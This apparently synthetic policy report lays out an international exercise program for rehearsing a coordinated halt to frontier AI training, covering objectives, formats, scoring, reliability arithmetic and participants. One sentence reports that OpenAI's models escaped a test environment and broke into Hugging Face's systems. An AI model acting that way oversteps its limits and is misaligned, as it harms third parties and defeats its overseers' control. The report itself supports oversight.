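# Designing an international exercise program for a coordinated halt to AI training

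## What a coordinated training halt would involve, and how much of it exists

A coordinated AI training halt is a joint decision by several states to temporarily stop the largest AI training runs in their territories, with each state able to check that the others have stopped. It would require a halt mechanism, meaning the agreements, laws, contacts and technical means that let states order, execute and check a halt. No such mechanism is in force, and no public drill of one is known. In 2026, however, leading AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees asked for the means to slow AI development if needed. Emergency planners in other fields routinely rehearse measures they hope never to use. An exercise program would let officials, companies and inspectors do the same for a halt, so that they find faults in the procedure before they depend on it.

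### What stops and what keeps running

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The chips process a batch of text or practice tasks, calculate how far the model's output fell short, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat the process for weeks or months. Training the most advanced models, called frontier models, requires many thousands of specialized chips (Barnett and Scher, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Those chips constantly exchange results, so they usually sit together in one data center or in a few with fast links between them.

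Control over a training run is divided among the AI company, the compute provider and the country where the data center is located. The AI company's engineers start the run, monitor it and can stop it. The compute provider owns the machines. It may be the AI company itself (Google trains on its own hardware) or a cloud company that rents out capacity and could cut the job off from outside. The country where the data center is located has legal power over the building and its operator, but the AI company may be headquartered in another country.

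A stopped training run can resume from its last checkpoint, a copy of the run's state that engineers save regularly because hardware fails often at this scale. The AI that people already use can also keep running, because answering a question uses a model's finished weights without changing them. A government could therefore order training to stop while hospitals, banks and schools carried on with the models they have. In this report, "training halt" means an ordered, temporary stop to training runs above an agreed size or capability.

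Barnett and Scher use "Halt" more broadly, to mean a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. That might take decades. A training halt is closer to the short pause that could precede such a moratorium.

Under the narrow definition, research continues during a training halt, and AI now does much of it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. A company with a paused run could use its existing models to develop better training methods, then make faster progress once training resumed. A three-month halt would therefore probably delay AI development by less than three months.

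### Building the switch before deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2000. They want a Halt, and they think the present course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many experts dispute that. But their most relevant proposal here is a more modest one, to build an "off switch" before anyone has decided to halt. This is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt on demand.

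The case for starting now is that a halt might one day be necessary and the infrastructure for it could take years to build. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the paper stresses that a clear warning may never come, or may come too late to start building. The work therefore has to begin while people still disagree about whether they will need it. The *Summary* adds that haste matters because controls on advanced chips are promising now, while few suppliers make them, but will weaken if that supply chain spreads. Even someone who doubts that AI threatens extinction might want the monitoring, which would also help against terrorism and geopolitical destabilization.

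MIRI describes two ways a halt could begin. A disaster that governments recognize as a "warning shot" could lead them to agree quickly on a short pause, or they could decide to act without waiting for a disaster. The United States might pause alone at first, if it were confident that other powers' systems posed no threat yet, and use that pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI thinks that starting internationally is likely safer and politically easier.

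All this is persuasive as long as the switch is cheap and harmless while idle, which is not obvious. Monitoring chips and data centers costs money and reduces privacy every day, even if a halt never comes. An existing power is also easier to abuse than one a legislature would have to create. Barnett and Scher concede part of this, rating the off-switch route as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime.

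### Who asked for it in 2026

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. Requests from within the industry became more specific in 2026.

*When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic and released on June 4, argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They are worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people. A pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark expect verification to be harder than in other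 arms control because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the inputs are general-purpose, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The inspection systems behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark doubt that there is that much time for AI. They write that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. Anthropic expects that, given working verification, it would slow or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did so too.

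Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist backed an international organization that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development when needed (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI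 and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names a day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. By one estimate he reproduces, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's.

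The four percent who signed are a small and self-selected group, though a senior one, and their range of opinion is more informative than their number. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping altogether. People who would vote differently on a halt signed the same request for the tools, as we would expect if MIRI's argument is right.

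### The case against

Amodei signed in July, and in November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He gives three grounds: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He also thinks that the industry must slow down enough to steer. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with his company's conditional promise in June. He may mean that a pause is infeasible for now, with no way to check on rivals. Good verification would greatly weaken his first ground, since nobody could race ahead unseen, but it would not affect the second.

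His alternative still needs many of the same mechanisms as a halt. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he proposes a mandatory wait, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers may not use a markedly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. To enforce that across companies, a regulator has to define "markedly more capable", bind every company to the rule and find out who is breaking it. A halt poses harder versions of the same problems.

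OpenAI's stated position is that governments should decide the pace of AI progress. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says these decisions belong to democratic processes rather than individual labs. In September, however, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing is not stopping, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026). On November 30, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In a piece of the same title, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) read OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

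The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, opposes a coordinated halt altogether. Its researchers argue that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union do not trust each other enough to stop and would not open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, they say, and nobody could force a large state to comply even if inspectors caught it cheating. They add that a pause that did work would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. They grant that research on verification might be useful, but they concluded from their own attempt to set up a neutral body for attributing cyberattacks that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit, not knowing what to build. An exercise program does not overcome this objection, because showing states that a procedure works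 can't make them want it.

Other critics distrust the people asking for a slowdown. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists two complaints about the July statement: that it invites regulatory capture, and that the industry could stop its own work without the US government. One commenter quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June essay. These objections are a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules or evaluating their own performance in exercises, but they don't show that a halt mechanism would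 be a bad thing to have.

The most common objection in Washington is that a halt would hand the lead to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers worry that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China, and it ties roughly 40% of the US stock market to the AI story. The objection is strong against a unilateral pause, but it weakens against a coordinated one as verification improves, so much of the political argument depends on whether states can confirm a stop.

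Some people, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who complained of "softpedaling", think the July signatories asked for too little. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had gone much further with an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The letter had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

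### What is missing, and what an exercise can test without it

No agreement obliges any state to halt AI training. The White House has taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, but a hotline would not commit either country to act on the other's reports.

There is no agreed trigger either, nor a common scale for setting one. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as an industry-wide metric for capability. Until states agree on a metric, the phrase "above an agreed size or capability" remains undefined.

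States also lack a common legal power to halt training. This summer US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, as Nolan recounts. A government can therefore act quickly on a finished model, but it is unclear whether the same powers cover one still in training. Competition law might also prevent companies from voluntarily stopping together. Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver so that they can coordinate, but Europe has nobody to ask for one, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

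Last, no system exists for verifying a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, but they did so on their own initiative, and no foreign inspector had the right to confirm the delays.

An exercise can work around most of these gaps by using a mock agreement. The organizers write a short text with an invented threshold and trigger and named adjudicators, and the participants act as if it bound them, using real staff, phone lines, statutes and computing clusters. If two delegations read the mock trigger differently, diplomats should know that before they negotiate a real one.

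A coordinated halt has four steps. First, the states that decide on the halt notify every participating government. Second, each government invokes its national law to issue an order that binds the companies on its territory. Third, the companies and compute providers pause the training runs. Fourth, each state confirms that the others have stopped.

The steps of a halt can fail in different ways. In a hypothetical case, three states decide on a halt late on a Friday. In the first, the duty officer receives the message but can't tell whether it is genuine. In the second, government lawyers discover that their statute covers selling AI models but not training them. One company's training run spans data centers in two of the states, and the company receives only one of the two orders to stop. In the third state, a company complies at once but uses the idle chips to serve customers, so the site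 draws about as much power as before and foreign observers conclude that it is cheating.

With three states and four steps, a halt can fail at twelve points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each state completes each step successfully 90% of the time and that failures are independent. The whole halt then succeeds with probability 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. Real failures would not be independent, since one badly drafted clause could cause all three governments to fail at once. But steps that each look fairly reliable can still combine into a halt that usually fails. Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate of each step to 99% would raise that of the whole halt to about 89%.

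## Choosing what to test, in what format, and how to score it

An exercise makes a future halt more likely to work only if it shows which step failed and why, so organizers have to write down beforehand what each step must achieve and by when. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out a standard method for this in its manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which is meant for hospitals, businesses and governments preparing for any kind of disaster. The current edition replaced a 2013 version. FEMA reviews the manual every six years or as needed, so a new edition may be close, but a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposed keeping HSEEP's standard report forms in use.

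### Objectives that an observer can mark

"Improve coordination" is a popular objective, perhaps because it is too vague to fail. The same vagueness prevents an observer from telling whether two ministries have met it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem with its tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, in which participants discussed what they would do in a described situation. In *Thoughts*, one participant, josephtlucas, praised the event but complained that "information sharing" was too broad a problem, because it covers many kinds of information and many pairs of sharer and recipient. It would have been better to ask which data each party lacked, which might have revealed that the channels existed but people thought them too risky to use.

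FEMA recommends objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, a city's staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill, using the city's own notification system and following its emergency plan. Anyone can check whether they met the time limit. FEMA also builds its performance thresholds from a task, a time limit and a size. The size is easy to forget, but it matters because a company that can pause one training run in an hour may need a day to pause twelve.

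Each objective in a halt exercise needs a start event, an end event and a time stamp that the people being tested do not control. The table gives an example with invented time limits, and the states would have to set real ones. A "contact point" is the office in each state that must receive and answer halt messages at any hour, and the "control team" is the group that runs the exercise.

| Step | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Met if | Source of the time stamp |
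|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | the control team releases the exercise message | every contact point has checked that the message is genuine and repeated its content back | all reply within 30 minutes | message logs at both ends |
| Legal order | the contact point completes that reply | every company named in the order acknowledges it | all acknowledge within 12 hours, and the signatory had the legal power to sign | the signed order and the companies' receipts |
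| Pause | the last company acknowledges the order | the government declares that every run on the list has saved a checkpoint and stopped | this takes no more than 2 hours, and the runs really have stopped | the other states' receipts for the declaration, and logs of the software that schedules jobs on the chips |
| Confirmation | the government makes that declaration | every other state records "stopped", "running" or "cannot tell" | all answer within 72 hours, and correctly | dated findings, compared with the control team's record |

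Within each state, the event that ends one step starts the clock for the next, so delays between offices are counted. The confirmation step must also be scored for accuracy, because an inspector who always answered "stopped" would be fast but provide no useful information. The control team therefore has to know what is really running, and it may stage a breach (a seeded violation) to see whether inspectors notice. An inspector can honestly answer "cannot tell", but this counts as a failure because a government that can't tell whether its rivals have stopped has little reason to stay stopped itself.

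Organizers should also avoid giving one exercise several purposes. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies, recommends choosing a single primary aim early because aims can conflict. For example, staff who get stuck should receive help in a training exercise but not in an assessment. Even so, most of the exercises in the review had several aims.

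### Formats, and a rule for choosing between them

FEMA's manual describes seven formats. Participants talk through a scenario in seminars, workshops, tabletops and games, and act in real time in drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. In a functional exercise of a halt, staff would use their real procedures and channels without stopping any computation. In a live exercise, the counterpart of FEMA's full-scale format, companies would pause computing jobs. The table applies these formats to a halt, and its entries on cost and risk are judgments rather than measurements.

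| Format | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar or workshop | gaps in laws and in the text of the agreement | how people act under pressure | a day of specialists' time | very little |
| Tabletop | disputes over who decides and what the agreement means | whether people would do what they say | a day or two of senior officials' time, after weeks of preparation | false confidence |
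| Game | how states respond to each other's moves, including cheating | whether procedures work | similar, plus the design of rules | players mistake a move for a real intention |
| Drill | whether one function works, such as answering a message | failures in passing work between offices | minutes or hours | someone takes the message for a real one |
| Functional | slow handovers, outdated contact lists, missing signatures | whether runs stop and restart | a day or more for staff and observers in every state | the same, on a larger scale |
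| Live | whether runs stop, checkpoints load and outsiders can see the difference | whether leaders would order a real halt | all of the above, plus idle chips | lost work and exposed trade secrets |

A reasonable rule is to pick the cheapest format in which the failure you fear could actually happen. The hypothetical Friday-night halt went wrong in four ways, each suited to a different format. Lawyers reading the statute in a workshop could have discovered that it did not cover training. A drill would have shown that the duty officer could not tell whether the message was genuine. A functional exercise would have been needed to show that a company with a run in two states received only one order. Probably only a live exercise would have revealed the company that looked like it was cheating because it had filled its idle chips with customers' work, since participants in a discussion would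 have assumed that chips at a paused site stay idle.

Under this rule, most faults in a halt mechanism call for a cheaper test than a live exercise. But discussion alone won't find them all. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which practice under realistic pressure exposed errors that discussions had missed.

A live exercise doesn't have to be large, either. If a chip costs $2 an hour and a pause lasts three hours, idling 50,000 chips would cost $300,000, while idling 500 would cost $3,000. The smaller exercise can still show whether the operator knows which command to give and whether an observer can see the result, although it can't show that the largest runs restart cleanly.

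### The arithmetic of a chain

A halt succeeds only if every step succeeds, which is why the earlier three-state example succeeded only about 28% of the time with steps that each succeeded 90% of the time. In a single state with four independent steps of the same reliability, all four succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If five states receive the decision through a single broadcast, its transmission counts as one shared step. Each state still has to issue its order, pause its runs and take part in confirming the halt, which makes 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 steps. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

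For the whole halt to succeed 90% of the time, each of its 16 steps must succeed about 99.3% of the time (*r*¹⁶ = 0.9), which allows each step roughly one failure in 150 attempts. Few organizations know whether their emergency procedures are that reliable.

Real failures are not independent, however, because governments can share a badly drafted clause or a holiday weekend that empties all their legal offices at once. Suppose that every step succeeds 98% of the time on nine days out of ten, but only 18% of the time on the tenth, which is a bad day everywhere. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9). But the whole halt succeeds about 65% of the time, rather than the 19% given by multiplying the averages, because most failures fall on bad days, when the halt would fail anyway. If we know only that each step averages 90%, and not how often steps fail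 together, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

So the simple product can be far too pessimistic. But a program that always held its exercises on quiet weekday mornings would measure 98% per step and never test on the kind of day when a halt almost certainly fails. Governments are also more likely to order a real halt during a crisis than on a quiet morning.

Shared causes of failure undermine backups too. If two message channels each fail one time in ten, independently, both will fail one time in a hundred. If both fail only when the same duty officer is asleep, they fail together one time in ten and the second channel adds nothing. So organizers can't just test each link separately and multiply the results. They also need to run some exercises on the whole chain, under difficult conditions as well as normal ones, and they should usually repair a fault that several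 states share before one that affects a single office.

### How little ten passes prove

If a procedure has passed ten exercises out of ten, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 26%. Let *p* be its unknown chance of failing on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of ten straight passes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make such a streak less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741, so *p* ≈ 0.259.

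After *n* straight passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 straight passes. Each step of the five-state halt would need to be 99.3% reliable, and demonstrating that takes about 455.

Contact points could answer one test message a day and reach 455 tests in fifteen months, but nobody is going to pause the world's largest training runs that many times. Confidence in the expensive steps has to come mostly from understanding why a procedure works and from testing its parts at small scale, with an occasional full test as a check. Pooling results across states doesn't help much. Ten passes in each of five states count as fifty only if the states' procedures are equally reliable and fail independently, and procedures similar enough to pool probably share the same faults.

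A single failure is usually more useful than a single pass, because it points to a fixable problem. Strictly speaking, the fix creates a new procedure, so the count of passes restarts at zero.

### Observers, marks and the after-action report

In FEMA's scheme, a lead evaluator recruits and trains observers who know the field they are watching. Each observer works from a guide that lists the tasks and thresholds for that exercise. If an exercise has several venues, FEMA advises organizers to consider placing observers at each one. A halt exercise would need at least two observers at each site, one of them from another state, and they should score the objectives separately before comparing notes.

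*Hospital incident command system (HICS) performance in Iran; decision making during disasters*, a study of hospital tabletop exercises, reports that agreement between evaluators was not measured and that the cut-offs between performance levels were arbitrary, though based on expert consensus. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* describes a better method, used in two full-scale aircraft-accident exercises in 2008 and 2010. Both exercises had the same setup, and evaluators with standardized training filled in prepared templates at fixed locations. The researchers could therefore compare the two directly, and found that the score of the command team outside the hospital had risen from 3 points to 15.

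Each objective should get one of three marks: met, not met or not tested. Observers should also record the actual time taken, because a reply after 31 minutes and one after nine hours both miss a 30-minute limit but need different fixes.

The after-action report records what an exercise showed and what must be fixed, by whom and by when. Participants first discuss the exercise as soon as play ends, while they still remember what confused them. The evaluators then merge their notes, the message logs and the documents into a single timeline. FEMA keeps this reconstruction separate from the analysis of why things happened, which is sensible because people who disagree about blame can often still agree about when events happened. Next, the evaluators compare the timeline with the plan and trace each gap to its root cause. They circulate a draft, and the participants meet to settle the corrective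 actions, the deadlines and who is responsible for each.

A finding from a halt exercise might read like this hypothetical one:

> State B's contact point took 94 minutes to confirm the message, and the limit was 30. The duty officer could not check the authentication code because the codes were in a safe that only day staff could open. As a result, the companies in State B received their orders an hour late. The head of the duty office will give night staff access by March 1, and the control team will repeat the test at night within a month.

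A worse report would say that State B should strengthen its authentication procedures. Nobody could tell later whether it had.

FEMA's after-action meeting aims for final consensus on the findings, which suits an international exercise badly because it would give every state a veto over anything embarrassing. It would be safer to let states correct factual errors in the timeline and attach a dissent to the analysis, but not negotiate the marks. The paperwork need not be heavy. The Federal Register notice estimates that 253 state, local and tribal governments will submit 471 exercise reports, plans and support requests a year, taking 14,458 hours, or about 31 hours per submission. A report that several governments had to clear for secrets would take longer.

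### How scores mislead

Staff who know the scenario in advance can rehearse their answers. Their scores then measure memory, and the offices that most wanted to look good will score highest. During an exercise, the control team gives participants pieces of scenario information, called injects, at planned moments. Organizers can keep the injects secret beforehand and change them for each exercise. They can also run no-notice tests, which staff do not know are coming.

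An organizing government that has spent political capital on a halt mechanism would rather not announce that it failed, and the easiest way to avoid this is to set generous limits and invite only the best-prepared companies. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, found that participants rated the exercises lowest on identifying key gaps. If everyone meets every objective, the exercise was probably too easy. Organizers can guard against this by fixing the limits in advance, based on what a halt would require. If the danger that prompted a halt could grow within two days, a mechanism that takes three has failed, even if it ran smoothly.

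Participants' satisfaction is another poor substitute for measuring performance. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* reports an average improvement of 34.8 percentage points, but participants in the exercises rated themselves, and only 17 people took part in the full-scale one. Such ratings may be accurate, but they may also reflect how interesting participants found the exercise.

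The most likely error in a halt exercise is counting steps as done when nobody performed them. A facilitator says "assume the order has gone out", the discussion moves on, and the final report describes a successful halt. Suppose a halt takes 16 steps, and participants attempt 12, succeed at 11, and assume the other four. They have succeeded at 92% of the steps they attempted but only 69% of the full chain.

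In *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues (2026) examined public documents on European health security. They recorded separately whether each one described a policy, an established mechanism, a working function, a completed exercise or use in a real event. Policies and mechanisms appeared more often than exercises or real use. A halt program could label each of its steps the same way, so that people don't mistake a signed agreement for a tested one.

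Averaging results across steps is also misleading. A halt in which 15 of 16 steps succeed scores 94%, even though one state may still be training models. The only fair score for the whole chain is therefore pass or fail.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Research mostly finds that practice helps, but the evidence is weaker than the popularity of exercises would suggest. The clearest measurements compare one exercise with the next. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues (2022) put four Swiss hospital pharmacies through two full-scale exercises each, at least four months apart. Four assessors recorded whether each expected action was done and rated its quality. The share of actions done rose from 69% to 84%, and the average time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The 23-minute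 average leaves out one pharmacy that never assembled a team, so the true improvement was larger than the averages show.

Three of the four pharmacies had no disaster plan before the first exercise, and all three wrote one before the second. The pharmacy that already had a plan assembled its team in 5 minutes the first time but completed only 71% of the actions, barely more than average. Having a plan seems to have helped people assemble faster without making them much better at carrying out the response. But the study had no control group, the pharmacies' own chiefs were among the assessors, and every pharmacy faced the same scenario first, so the second one may have been easier.

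Reviews of many such studies reach similar conclusions, with similar reservations. Baxter, Ahmed and Lee (2026) reviewed 17 observational studies in *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*. Skills and confidence generally improved, often for up to six months, but the risk of bias was high to very high, and in one study only 14 of 42 participants took the follow-up quiz. In another, staff did weekly drills averaging seven minutes. Over 26 weeks they completed more of the critical actions but did not become significantly faster, which is a reason to score time and completion separately in a halt exercise. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 papers in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*. Many of the papers relied on questionnaires, and the reviewers called for more rigorous evaluation.

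Evidence from real emergencies is much scarcer, because disasters rarely follow soon after an exercise. An exception was the bombing of the Manchester Arena in England on May 22, 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, local health services had held a tabletop exercise for 108 staff and a real-time exercise in which hospitals handled simulated casualties from an attack. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to that year's attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. They compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not, on 18 measures such as clarity of roles, communication and quality of response. The groups differed on only one measure, with exercise participants feeling that their training had prepared them better.

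That difference is too large to attribute to chance across 18 comparisons, but it concerns how people felt. The two groups gave about equal ratings of how well they had responded. The exercises may still have helped, because people who attended reported that colleagues who had not attended benefited from working alongside them, which would shrink any gap between the groups. In the interviews, responders also described specific changes. Managers used a new plan for distributing casualties because the exercise had given them confidence in it, and one clinician kept operating-theatre space free for head injuries, as the exercise had taught. These accounts are more persuasive than the survey, though they too come from the participants.

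In the same study, 24 of the 28 respondents (86%) who had attended the real-time exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended the tabletop. These groups are small and share eight people, and the tabletop was mainly for commanders, while the real-time exercise involved more front-line staff. Still, the result fits the view that people should practice the actions they will have to take.

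There is even less evidence on exercises between countries. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* notes that countries which had exercised together reported a better response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but that is again their own assessment. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, had already pointed out that there was little research on what exercise data can prove. Formal ratings of preparedness don't solve this problem. Goniewicz and colleagues cite an analysis of 177 countries in which pandemic-preparedness indices had no meaningful association with COVID-19 infection or fatality rates.

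Exercises therefore probably improve the particular things people practice, at least for some months, and they expose missing plans. We can only guess whether these benefits would carry over to a halt. Officials who have never handled a halt order may have more to gain from practice than doctors who treat injured people every week. But hospital staff all want the patients to live, while some participants in a halt exercise may want to make the mechanism look unworkable or their own compliance look better than it is.

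## Who must take part, and who runs the exercise

An exercise can find faults only in the work its participants do. If a company sends only its lawyer, organizers may learn that the company would obey an order to stop training, but not whether its engineers could carry it out. The participants should therefore include the people who would carry out each of the four steps of a halt.

### Who has to be there

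| Participant | Step | Whom to send | What the exercise misses if the seat is empty or the person too junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader or deputy | Notification | someone who can order a halt without asking anyone else | how long a decision takes and what evidence is enough, since an adviser can only say what they would recommend |
| Outside evaluator | Notification | a specialist who has tested frontier models | whether independent experts agree that the trigger has been met |
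| Contact point | Notification | the duty officers who would really be on shift | whether night staff can check a message and wake the right people |
| Ministry or regulator | Legal order | the official who would sign, with a lawyer | whether the law covers training, and whose signature counts |
| AI developer | Pause | an executive who can give up training time, and an engineer who runs the job | whether the company knows of all its large runs and can stop them cleanly |
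| Compute provider | Pause | an executive who can suspend a customer, and an engineer who controls the cluster | whether the provider can cut off a developer that does not respond |
| Data center operator | Pause and confirmation | the site manager | whether inspectors can get in, and what the power meters show |
| Inspector from another state | Confirmation | someone whose finding their own government would accept | whether a rival would believe that training had stopped |

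The contact point is the only role for which a participant can be too senior. If a ministry sends the head of its operations center, the exercise measures how well the head handles a message that would go to the night shift in a real halt.

Leaders are the hardest participants to recruit. A president won't spend two days on a tabletop exercise but might join a half-hour call in the middle of one, which is probably closer to how a real decision would reach them. A deputy can stand in if they have the power to decide. Organizers can check this by asking every participant beforehand what they could approve without phoning anyone. If the answer is "nothing", the person they would phone should be on call during the exercise. If that person isn't available, the control team has to assume the approval, and observers should mark that step "not tested".

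### How few companies and states would be enough

A first exercise could be small, because a few companies own the largest clusters. The five largest are in the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits. The table gives its late-November estimates of each cluster's capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

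| Site | Owner | Users | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

These five sites have about 28% of the power capacity of the 99 that Epoch AI tracks. Seven companies own or use them, counting Cursor as part of SpaceX, which bought it. Google would be the eighth, and is missing from the table only because it spreads its chips across many sites. Epoch expected 15 Google sites to be running by this fall. Its figures for them, some of which are projections, add up to about 2.2 million H100 equivalents. That is more than Colossus 2 has, although no single Google site has much more than 300,000.

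At most of the sites in the table, at least one developer trains on another company's machines, so organizers should invite developers and providers in pairs. If Anthropic attended without Amazon, organizers would not learn whether Amazon could stop a run at New Carlisle that Anthropic had failed to stop.

The United States and China would cover most of the world's capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate that the United States had about 70% of global AI compute and China roughly 15%. The known Chinese sites are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The eight American companies plus two or three Chinese ones would therefore make a fairly complete first exercise. A minimal exercise could include only Anthropic, Amazon and Alibaba, which both develops models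 and owns data centers.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then listed were Chinese, and attributes this to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building. An exercise based on public rankings would therefore rehearse stopping the clusters that are easiest to identify.

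The rankings also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first in early November, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. By the end of the month, Epoch put Colossus 2 at 1,246. Its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so the order of the top few is unreliable. Epoch also warns that one data center is not necessarily one training run. Organizers can use the rankings to decide whom to invite, but they need the developers' own lists to know what has to stop.

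An exercise with only the United States and China would not cover companies that train in another country. OpenAI is due to use a site in the United Arab Emirates that the Emirati company G42 owns. Epoch projects that the site will have 250,000 H100 equivalents this month and 2 million by the start of 2028, and 2 million is more than any site has today. It also expected a site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, to reach 490,000 by October, and lists no user for it. Participants in a two-state exercise would not have to work out whether Washington or Abu Dhabi would tell OpenAI to stop in the Emirates if states ordered a halt, or what would happen if only one of them did.

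### Two footholds

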